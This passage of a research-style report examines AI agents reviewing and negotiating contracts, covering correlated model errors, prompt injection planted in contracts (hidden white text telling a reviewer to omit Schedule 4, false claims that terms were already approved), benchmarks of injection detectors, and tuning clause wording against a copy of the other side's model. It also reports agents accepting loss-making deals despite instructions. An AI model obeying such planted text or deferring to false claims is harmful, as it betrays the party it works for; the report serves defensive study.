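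The models' confidence was little help in spotting their errors. Where familiar words had been redefined, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. A lawyer who checks only the findings an agent marks as uncertain would miss many of these errors.

Providing the definition helped much more than asking again. On the artificial vocabulary, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own definition from general knowledge, accuracy reached only 71%. Results on real contracts were mixed. On 1,500 contract questions, definitions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra only from 79% to 84%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. On a separate set of 671 questions written around the definitions, accuracy rose from 77% to 98%.

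Faulty questions may explain part of the difference. Models wrote the questions and the answer key. When one of the researchers checked 27 questions, 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source. That sample deliberately included many doubtful questions, so the overall share of faulty ones is probably lower.

### Correlated errors outside contracts

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 general multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models in the group of 349 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In the group of 71, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%.

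This measure differs from r, which counts whether two reviewers fail on the same item, whatever mistakes they make. In a negotiation, if the two agents misread Schedule 4 in different ways, their disagreement may lead someone to read it properly, but if they misread it in the same way, each appears to confirm the other. Shared misreadings seem common in legal questions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

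Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. They report that Goel and colleagues (2025) used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Better models can still make contracts safer, even if their misses become more correlated. Suppose a new generation of models cuts the miss rate from 13% to 8%, while the correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.70. The share of defects that both agents miss then falls from 7.8% to 5.8%, but the second agent catches only about 28% of what the first one misses, down from 40%.

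*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether this overlap comes simply from difficult questions. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. If difficulty for people explained the overlap, the correlation should have stayed about the same, but it fell to 0.06. Items can still be difficult for models for reasons that don't affect people, but that would still be the kind of shared blind spot this section is about.

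Kohli also converted the correlation into a number of independent votes, using the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k reviewers with average correlation r. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 therefore count as about 2.2 independent votes. Across the three main sets of questions, the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while panels of ten people counted as an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. The estimate for people uses labels drawn at random from the 100 available for each item, so it accounts for some items being harder than others but not for some people tending to think alike. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer current.

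### Would a reviewer from another developer help?

The bookkeeping firm could reduce shared misses by choosing a model from a different developer than the host's. This should help most if the firm would otherwise use the same model as the host. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across the repeated answers and 0.42 across the different models. If each reviewer misses 13% of defects, the lower correlation would reduce the share that both miss from 10.7% to 6.4%. The benefit might be smaller in a real negotiation, because the two sides give their agents different instructions, which may already make two copies of one model behave less alike.

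Whether the two sides use the same model seems to matter much more than whether their models come from the same developer. The table compares pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. The first two rows come from Chen's tests of 15 models and the third from Kohli's panel, which had only two same-family pairs. The last two rows come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which compared 15 open-weight models. The last two columns apply the joint-miss formula with a 13% miss rate.

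| Task | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed general questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| Harder general questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| True or false claims, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| True or false claims, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 | 6.4% | 5.6% |

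Changing families lowers the joint-miss rate by between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points, provided the new model is just as accurate. If it isn't, the firm can end up worse off. For reviewers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the host's agent misses 13% of defects. If the firm's agent also misses 13%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.54, they both miss the same 7.8% of defects. If the firm switches to another developer's model that misses 20%, and the correlation falls to 0.44, that share rises to 8.5%, because the new agent's higher error rate outweighs the lower correlation.

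Gorbett and colleagues found little or no gain from pairing models from different families. They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. With one method, same-family pairs did so for 9.8% of false claims and cross-family pairs for 8.9%. With the other, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate than average, and when the researchers left these out, the second method showed no difference. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. However, the researchers used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity, and the comparison might come out differently for written answers.

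A brand name can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most alike at 0.60. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement that the two were related. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more like a Gemma model's than a smaller Qwen model's. The second checker added most when one model was reluctant to reach a verdict and the other was more decisive, whatever their families. This pattern comes from only six set-ups, but it suggests that instructing a reviewing agent to raise concerns more readily might add some independence without a change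 of model.

Model family seems to matter more in some other tasks. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. Models from the same family shared errors, so all 17 voting together were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. Counting votes within each family first, and then across families, raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. Contract review may not resemble this task, but the result is a reason not to dismiss family differences altogether.

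For the bookkeeping firm, the evidence favours choosing the most accurate reviewer it can get, and preferring a different model from the host's when two options are about equally good. But the firm may not know which model the host uses, and it can only measure directly how many defects both models miss by running them on contracts with known defects.

### What a panel's agreement is worth

A company could also ask several models to review the same draft and trust the result if they agree. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. In Arbel and Hoffman's test on 119 contracts, all six models gave the same answer for 89 contracts, and that answer was wrong for only two. But both of those clauses reversed a default, and a buyer relies on its reviewer to find such unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman also discuss contracts that would name a panel of models to settle disputes. They conclude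 that a panel offers replication and a way to contest the answer "rather than independent verification".

In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If models with the same accuracy had made errors independently, their shared answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

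The correlation between pairs can't show how often every reviewer on a panel will miss the same defect. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 of 100 defects, and every pair has 10 misses in common. All three might miss the same 10 defects, and each might miss another 10 alone. Or each pair might share a different 10, so that the third reviewer always catches what the other two miss. The pairwise correlation is 0.375 in both cases, but the panel misses 10 defects in the first case and none in the second.

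Chen found that panels of models fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with a prediction of about 2%. Chen also tested models on 79 science questions. At least one model got each question right when the models were given multiple-choice answers, but every model failed on 10 of the questions without them. A reviewing agent has no list of possible defects to choose from unless its playbook provides one, so multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often a whole panel misses a defect.

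Majority voting can also discard a correct warning. On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company with several reviewing agents may do better to send a lawyer every concern that any of them raises, although this would also bring more false alarms. Two agents on opposite sides of a deal can't fully reproduce this, because the host's agent has little reason to report a defect that hurts only the buyer.

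## Can one side write clauses that mislead the other side's model?

Some defects the buyer's agent misses may be deliberate, because the host can gain from a clause the agent will misread. Lawyers have long put unwelcome terms where an opponent might overlook them, but a host that can buy access to the buyer's model can also find out beforehand which wording the model misses.

### Instructions, false claims and ordinary wording

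The crudest method is to put an instruction to the reviewing model in the contract, which security researchers call prompt injection. A model receives its principal's request and the contract as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the contract as an instruction to follow. The drafter can hide the instruction from people, for example in white type on a white page, or present it openly as a clause about how automated systems should treat the agreement. In the hosting deal, the drafter might instruct the buyer's agent to leave Schedule 4 out of its summary.

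One side can mislead the other side's agent without giving it instructions, by making a false claim about the scope of the review. A clause might state that both sides' lawyers have already approved the data protection terms, or that those terms are in another document outside the review. An agent that believes this may stop looking. Honest contracts contain similar statements, because parties do put terms in side letters, so the reviewer has to check whether the claim is true.

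Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested a similar claim on AI judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether another agent had completed a task. A false note that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Notes that asserted a fault swayed a judge more than notes that only asked it to check for one. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had reached the right answer and then deferred to the supposed expert.

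The effect might be smaller in a contract. The note had only about half as much influence when it appeared partway through the record the judge was inspecting, and a contract clause is likewise part of the material the reviewer inspects. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were also harder to mislead into approving bad work than into condemning good work, and a drafter wants the reviewer to approve the clause.

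A drafter can also mislead a model without giving it orders or telling it anything false. A host that wants the $60,000 cap to apply to stolen backups could say so in clause 12, where any reviewer would see it. It could instead deliberately use the narrow definition of "Customer Data" from the earlier example, which leaves out backups. That definition is just as visible and enforceable, but a reviewer is more likely to overlook its effect. The drafter can exploit any known weakness of the model in this way, including a tendency to miss contradictions between distant sections or off-market terms.

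Wording like the narrow definition is the hardest to detect. A tool can search for sentences addressed to a machine, and a lawyer can check whether anyone approved the data protection terms. To catch the narrow definition, the reviewer has to work out how the contract affects its own side, and the drafter chose the wording because the reviewer is likely to get that wrong.

It is also the hardest to condemn. Honest hosts write narrow definitions too, perhaps because they charge extra to insure backups, and the text looks the same whatever the motive. The Polish lawyer Robert Nogacki, in Kancelaria Skarbiec's *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), distinguishes between letting the other side's tool misread a contract through its own weakness and building the text so that it must. That is a reasonable line, but it depends on what the drafter knew and intended. The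 host's records of its tests might show this, but the contract will not. (A later section discusses fraud and mistake.)

### Known cases

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a party planting text in a real contract to mislead the other side's model, though lawyers have warned about the possibility. The known legal cases of planted text involve court filings. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a client alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, mentions the risk that a business competitor or opponent could plant instructions in a document it sends for review.

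In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers who had hidden white text in a petition. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the text directed the court's AI systems to review the petition but not challenge it. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that in August a Connecticut court found instructions in tiny white text in the filings of a plaintiff without a lawyer, and revoked his right to file electronically. The Connecticut courts don't use AI to review filings, so the text could not have worked. The judge still held that the attempt was improper, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

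The only large count of prompt injections in real documents comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. More than 90% of the injections contained no instruction, only extra skills or experience that applicants had hidden in the file, presumably to match the employer's screening criteria. The next section covers a negotiation competition at MIT where prompt injection also appeared.

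Businesses may be more cautious than job applicants about hiding instructions in a document. A signed contract stays on file for years, anyone can reveal white type by selecting the text, and a lawyer who hides instructions risks professional discipline. These risks don't deter a drafter who misleads the model with ordinary wording. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that this is rare, since a victim would probably blame the loss on a bad review.

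### How well do detection tools work?

Companies can screen documents for injected instructions before a reviewing agent reads them. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven freely downloadable detectors, which are small models trained to recognise prompt injection. The tests used 683 commercial contracts from a company's review service and 510 public contracts from American securities filings.

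The researchers first ran the detectors on the unaltered contracts to count false alarms. They then inserted nine kinds of instruction into 60 contracts from each collection and compared each detector's scores for the altered and original versions. In the last column of the table, 1 means the detector always scored the altered contract as more suspicious, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two rows show results for general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to look for manipulation.

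| Detector | False alarms, company contracts | False alarms, public contracts | Altered against original, company contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100.0% | 0.68 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100.0% | 0.83 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.48 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.37 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 0.70 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.70 |
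| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.65 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.50 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

The length of contracts helps explain the false alarms. Most of the detectors split a contract into pieces of a few hundred words and flag the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. The median contract had 13 pieces. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of pieces at random, it would flag about 49% of contracts that long (1 − 0.95¹³). Lawyers who get an alarm on almost every contract will soon ignore the alarms.

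The detectors with few false alarms missed most of the attacks. A search for five sets of stock phrases caught 22% of the planted instructions with almost no false alarms, and none of the eleven detectors beat it on both measures. Some detectors also reacted to any added text. For example, the deepset detector scored 0.83 for attacks and 0.72 for harmless insertions.

Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences that varied in wording and purpose to test what the detectors respond to. Adding a stock phrase telling a model to ignore its orders raised most detectors' scores sharply. Whether a sentence contained a harmful instruction mattered much less. The best detector flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than a harmless request to AI systems, while Opus 4.8 flagged them 98 points more often. Seven of the eleven detectors gave lower scores to sentences that named an AI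 system as their reader. A drafter who puts an instruction into ordinary contract language would therefore get past most of the detectors.

The detectors failed almost completely on false claims about scope. Their developers had trained them to find instructions, and these claims contain none. The Claude models caught some of the false claims, and the cheaper Haiku caught more than Opus.

The researchers also tried a two-stage check, in which Haiku screens the contract and Opus reviews whatever Haiku flags. On the company contracts, this caught 90% of the planted instructions without a false alarm and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus alone. Haiku flagged 80% of the contracts with a harmless request to AI systems, but Opus cleared all of those. However, because Opus has to confirm every alarm, the two-stage check would discard some of Haiku's correct warnings about false scope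 claims.

Heimann and colleagues work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, and planted the attacks themselves. They also had a model from another developer write a second set of attacks without seeing the first. Most detectors did about as well on the second set, but two did much worse. The detectors' ranking also changed when the attacks concerned confidentiality instead of service levels, so a buyer can't assume the best detector for one question is the best for another.

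The result for the Claude models is less certain than it looks in the table. Haiku's rates equal one and three false alarms in 60 contracts, so the researchers probably ran these models on a sample of each collection. If so, Opus's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. The study also left out text hidden by its formatting. It measured whether a detector flagged the planted text, not whether the text would have changed a reviewing agent's conclusions. It did not test ordinary wording that a model is likely to misread, and a detector that looks for text aimed at machines has no basis for flagging a narrow definition of "Customer Data".

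### Can ordinary wording fool a model?

Nogacki writes that nobody has yet run a controlled experiment on whether openly slanted contract language misleads AI reviewers. Studies of other documents give mixed evidence.

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) came closest to contract review. The researchers looked for a few words that, when added to an unfair clause in a website's terms of service, would make a small detection model accept it. When they could use the model's internal calculations to guide the search, eight added words cut its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. When they chose words only by analysing its training data, accuracy fell to about 60%. But the most effective additions were partly gibberish, which people easily noticed, and the detector was far weaker than current models.

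Sensible wording did less damage in *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 100 companies' climate disclosures to make the companies look greener, and then judge the results. When the writer was free to invent things, it presented plans as achievements. When it had to stay accurate, it mostly wrote more clearly and at greater length, and the judge could still tell strong disclosures from weak ones, especially when comparing two at a time. This is some evidence that honest rewording has limited power even when both sides use the same model. However, the writer could not see the judge's scores and try again.

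Slanted wording may matter most when a clause is borderline. Nogacki describes an experiment in which researchers added a fake reference to the worse of two answers. GPT-4 changed its preference in 4% to 9% of cases when the answers clearly differed in quality, but in 40% when they were close in quality. GPT-4 is an old model, and comparing answers differs from reviewing a contract. Still, a drafter might find it easier to make a slightly low liability cap look normal than to disguise a very low one.

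Models might also favour drafts written by similar models, without anyone intending it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models favour résumés they wrote themselves. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters and nine of them score the letters out of ten. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest bonus for a model's own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters no bonus. Seeing the CV also reduced the advantage of the model whose letters were most favoured, from 0.45 points to 0.12. A playbook might have a similar effect in contract review, because it gives the agent something besides style to consider when judging a draft.

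### Testing a clause on a copy of the reviewer

A drafter who knows which model the reviewer uses can test wording on it before sending the contract. The host can write several versions of a clause with the same legal effect, have a copy of the buyer's model review each one, and send a version that the copy doesn't flag.

Suppose the copy misses 13% of harmful clauses, the error rate from Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-clause test. A host that sends its first version has a 13% chance of getting it through. If the host tries twenty versions and the copy's misses are independent, the copy has a 94% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.87²⁰). The real figure would be lower, because a model that flags one version will probably flag similar ones. But the host can keep changing the wording until the copy misses the clause.

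The copy may have missed the clause by luck, and the buyer's agent may read it differently. If p is the miss rate of both agents and r is the correlation between their misses, the buyer's agent misses a clause that the copy missed with probability

p + r(1 − p)

If the copy misses a clause, the chance that the other side's model also misses it is 83% with the correlation of 0.80 that Chen found between repeated answers from one model, and 60% with Arbel and Hoffman's 0.54 for different models. If the misses were unrelated, it would be 13%, and testing would gain the host nothing. These correlations come from other tasks and from ordinary errors, so they only show roughly how much similarity could matter. The host can improve its odds by testing each version several times and keeping one that the copy misses every time.

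The host may not know the buyer's model, but it can test its wording on several leading ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) found that natural-sounding text tuned to manipulate one small model's rankings worked almost as well on other small models, though less well on the much larger GPT-5.1.

A party can also have honest reasons to test a draft on a model. If a contract names a model to help settle disputes, Arbel and Hoffman expect both parties to run the contract through that model before signing, which would reveal many accidental gaps. However, a party that finds a gap may keep quiet about it, either because it likes the model's answer or because it dislikes the answer but wants to avoid a disagreement that could end the deal. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could let parties investigate which models the other side used while drafting and what those models predicted. The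 same records could show that a host tried twenty definitions and sent the one that its copy of the reviewer missed.

### What the reviewer can do in return

The buyer can run tests too, and it can choose the model or questions after the draft arrives, when the host can no longer adjust the wording. It can also replace a suspicious clause with its own, which removes any wording the host had tuned.

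But the host learns more from its tests than the buyer does. The host knows what its clause does, so it can tell immediately when the copy gets it wrong. The buyer doesn't know which clause to suspect, and if its agent reports no problem, the clause may be harmless or the agent may have misread it.

Asking the agent specific questions is more useful than asking for a general review. If the bookkeeping firm asks how much it can claim when a thief copies its backups, the agent has to apply the definition to Schedule 4. Nogacki also suggests removing references to market practice, fairness and legal authority from a copy of the contract and comparing the agent's reviews of the two versions. If its assessment changes a lot, a lawyer should look at why. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes a related test of whether a legal model keeps its answer when someone adds an irrelevant legal reference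 and changes it when an exception or a legal consequence changes. None of these methods requires proof that the host intended to mislead anyone.

Private instructions make it harder for the host to reproduce the buyer's review. If the firm's playbook requires its agent to list everything that the definition of "Customer Data" leaves out, a clause that fooled the model without the playbook may fail. The content of the instructions also matters. Nogacki describes experiments in which hidden requests in scientific papers raised the scores that AI reviewers gave them. Telling the model not to follow instructions in the paper made no difference, but the attacks failed when the user had asked for a negative review. This suggests that a buyer should ask its agent how the contract could hurt the buyer, instead of asking for a balanced summary. The host can give its own copy of the model the same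 obvious instruction, but not the buyer's more specific questions.

A playbook does not stay secret for long if the two sides deal often. Every redline shows the host what the buyer's agent objected to and what it let through. A host with hundreds of customers on the same review product can learn from all of their redlines and try different wording on different customers.

Secrecy can also hurt the side that keeps the secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker, such as a lender, whose applicants change what they present to get a favourable decision. If the lender designs its rule for applicants who know it, but they respond to a mistaken guess, the lender can misjudge more of them. The researchers call the extra error the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which it is positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers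 in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise finds that hiding the current rule can weaken the limit on a decision-maker's mistakes when applicants infer the rule from earlier rules.

Neither model covers a drafter who searches for wording that a reviewer will misread, and secrecy clearly helps against such a drafter. But secrecy can also slow a deal with an honest host. A host that knows the firm needs cover for backups can offer it, while one that has to guess may send a draft that takes several rounds to fix. A buyer can get much of the benefit of both secrecy and openness by telling the host which terms it requires and keeping its prompts and test questions private. The bookkeeping firm has no playbook to keep private, so if it runs a popular review product on default settings, the host can reproduce most of the review by buying the same product.

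## What bargains result when the same model sits on both sides?

Two agents can reach a lopsided deal even when neither tries to mislead the other. The host and the bookkeeping firm might both negotiate through copies of one model. In experiments, such copies often don't meet in the middle, even though they are equally skilled. Most of these experiments are about prices, because it is easy to measure who gained what.

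### How two parties divide the gains

A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept. Suppose the host would rent out the servers for $4,000 a month or more, and the firm would pay up to $6,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The difference of $2,000 a month, or $48,000 over two years, is the surplus. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define the buyer's share of it as

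(b − p)/(b − s)

where b is the buyer's reservation price, s is the seller's and p is the price they agree on. At $5,000 a month, the firm gets half of the surplus. At $5,400 it gets 30%, and the host earns an extra $9,600 over the two years.

Two copies of one model won't necessarily settle on $5,000, because they have different roles. Suppose the model tends to ask for a lot when it sells and to raise its bids quickly when it buys. The host's copy sells and the firm's copy buys, so both habits push the price up. If the parties swapped roles, the firm would benefit instead. Human negotiators differ in skill, and those differences partly average out over many deals. When one model negotiates for both sides, its habits push every price in the same direction, so a company that mostly buys could lose a little each time.

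An uneven split can also be rational. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two parties take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with every round of delay. Let δ be the fraction of a deal's value that a party keeps if it waits one more round. If the party that makes the first offer has patience δ₁ and the other has δ₂, the first party's share is

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both parties have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the one that makes the first offer gets 53% of the surplus. If the other party's δ is only 0.4, the first mover gets 94%, because the impatient party would rather take a little now than wait. Finding out whether a model's habits have tilted a bargain therefore requires comparing the bargain with the split the parties' circumstances would justify.

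### Which role the habits favour

Liang and Xu made this comparison in a study of 9,840 negotiations between agents. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both know how much each side loses by waiting. The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium, the outcome if both agents reasoned perfectly and drew the right conclusions from each other's offers.

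The study covered nine models from three developers. In 2,160 of the negotiations, a model faced a copy of itself (self-play). The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

| Developer | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37.9% (GPT-5.2) | 41.9% (GPT-5-mini) | 39.8% (GPT-4o-mini) | 40% |
| Google | 53.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 51.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 44.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 50% |
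| Alibaba | 91.4% (Qwen3-Max) | 66.8% (Qwen3-32B) | 52.7% (Qwen2.5-14B) | 70% |

Rubinstein's formula is a better benchmark here than an even split. Averaged over the four patience settings, it gives the buyer about 43%, because the buyer was the less patient party in two settings and the seller in only one. By that standard, OpenAI's models came close to a rational division, while Alibaba's strongly favoured the buyer. But results varied a lot around these averages. Qwen3-Max accounts for much of the 70% buyer share among Alibaba's models, and three models per developer are too few to show whether the developer matters or only the particular model.

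The agents also split the surplus more equally than the benchmark did when one side was much less patient than the other. When the buyer was the impatient side, it got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When the seller was, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark. A host that can wait, dealing with a customer that needs servers tomorrow, might therefore gain less from its position than theory predicts.

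Persuasive language can't fully explain these differences, because the three developers' models ranked in the same order when the agents exchanged only numbers. Liang and Xu did not identify what in the models' training causes them.

Bergemann and colleagues found a similar contrast with other models. They ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon, in which each of five models bought from and sold to every model, including itself. When the reservation prices allowed a deal, DeepSeek-V3 buyers got 48.5% of the surplus from DeepSeek-V3 sellers, while o3 buyers got 32.3% from o3 sellers. The seller always named the first price, which may help sellers, but that rule applied to both models, so the difference between them must come from how they bargain.

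### The pull of the opening price

The high opening price o3 set as a seller probably explains much of its result. It asked for about three times its reservation price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then made large concessions to close the deal. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, but this did not offset the high opening price when it faced itself.

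Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, studied opening offers in 100 self-play games each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final price closely followed the seller's first offer, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini (1 would mean that a higher first offer always went with a higher final price). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the researchers expressed both prices as positions between the two reservation prices, and a change in a reservation price moves both positions together. But Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found a strong link when prices were measured in dollars. In their simulated car sales, the final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

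In the games that Ríos and colleagues ran, sellers often opened at a round number such as 50, whatever the item had cost them. This may help explain why, in their self-play games, the seller did better when the surplus was small and the buyer did better when it was large. The advantage switched at a surplus of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini.

Suppose the host's agent habitually opens at $5,000 and settles at $4,900. If the firm would have paid at most $5,100, the host gets 82% of the surplus. If the firm would have paid $7,000, the host gets only 30%, although both agents behaved the same way. A company that tests its model on one kind of contract therefore can't assume the model will favour the same side on another.

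People seem to adapt more than models do. *LLM Rationalis?* compares human negotiators with four models and reports that the models make opening offers at the extremes of the range in which a deal is possible, regardless of which side has more leverage.

### Gains that neither side gets

A shared model can also leave both parties worse off than necessary. In self-play, the agents that Liang and Xu tested reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark, and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to the extra time, depending on how patient the parties were.

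Those costs come from the discount factors in the agents' instructions, and Liang and Xu describe the figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of what delay costs a business. Real agents exchange offers in seconds, so the bookkeeping firm would hardly notice two extra rounds unless its owner had to approve each offer.

Loss-making contracts are a more serious problem. The researchers told every agent to refuse deals that would lose money, but the weakest model from each developer accepted one in 19.2% of negotiations on average. The rate was 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the strongest. Most of these deals came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini, at 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, at 20.0%. In 79% of the cases the researchers classified, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A buyer has to estimate its sales, while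 a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. The other side has little reason to point out the mistake, so a company that uses a weak model needs a separate program to check the figures before it signs.

When a deal has several terms, the agents can increase their joint gain by trading concessions. For example, a job candidate who cares about the start date can accept a slightly lower salary in exchange for the preferred date, if the employer cares about cost. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a job negotiation adapted from a business-school course. Each of 13 models negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0% of the largest possible joint gain, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%. Pairs of business students averaged 87.4%. The Claude pairs reached 90.3% with added software for tracking the other side's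 interests and planning each round.

Claude Opus 4.5 was nonetheless among the leading models when different models negotiated deals with several terms. A model that wins a good share from other models evidently won't always find the best deal with a copy of itself. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that groups of people and groups of models gained about the same overall, even though the models made more conservative trades.

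Cosentino and colleagues simulated car sales that come closer to a real contract. Each sale had ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and servicing, and the model Qwen3-235B played both sides. In some negotiations, the researchers gave an agent a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information but rarely benefited from it. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (an ideal deal).

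The sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for things like the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. When both agents had to write down what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer, the deals were no more efficient and more negotiations failed. In the hosting deal, an agent that learned how much the firm cares about its backups might offer to cover them, while a good negotiator would ask for a higher fee or a longer contract in return.

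### When one side has the stronger model

A model's results against itself are a poor guide to how it will do against other models. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 8.6% of the surplus against its own copy, but 21.0% against Gemini 3 Pro and 33.6% against GPT-5.2. Its 91.4% share as a buyer in self-play was therefore due in large part to the weak seller it faced. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with its own copy, yet it did best against the other two developers' strongest models, keeping 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller.

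In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it got the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. Strong buyers could also push weak sellers into losses. On items where no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, while o3 never sold at a loss when the buyer was also o3.

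A person can also be the weaker side. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 buy a property from trained business students, and it took 60.3% of the surplus on average. In a job negotiation with several terms, the students got slightly more than GPT-5, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

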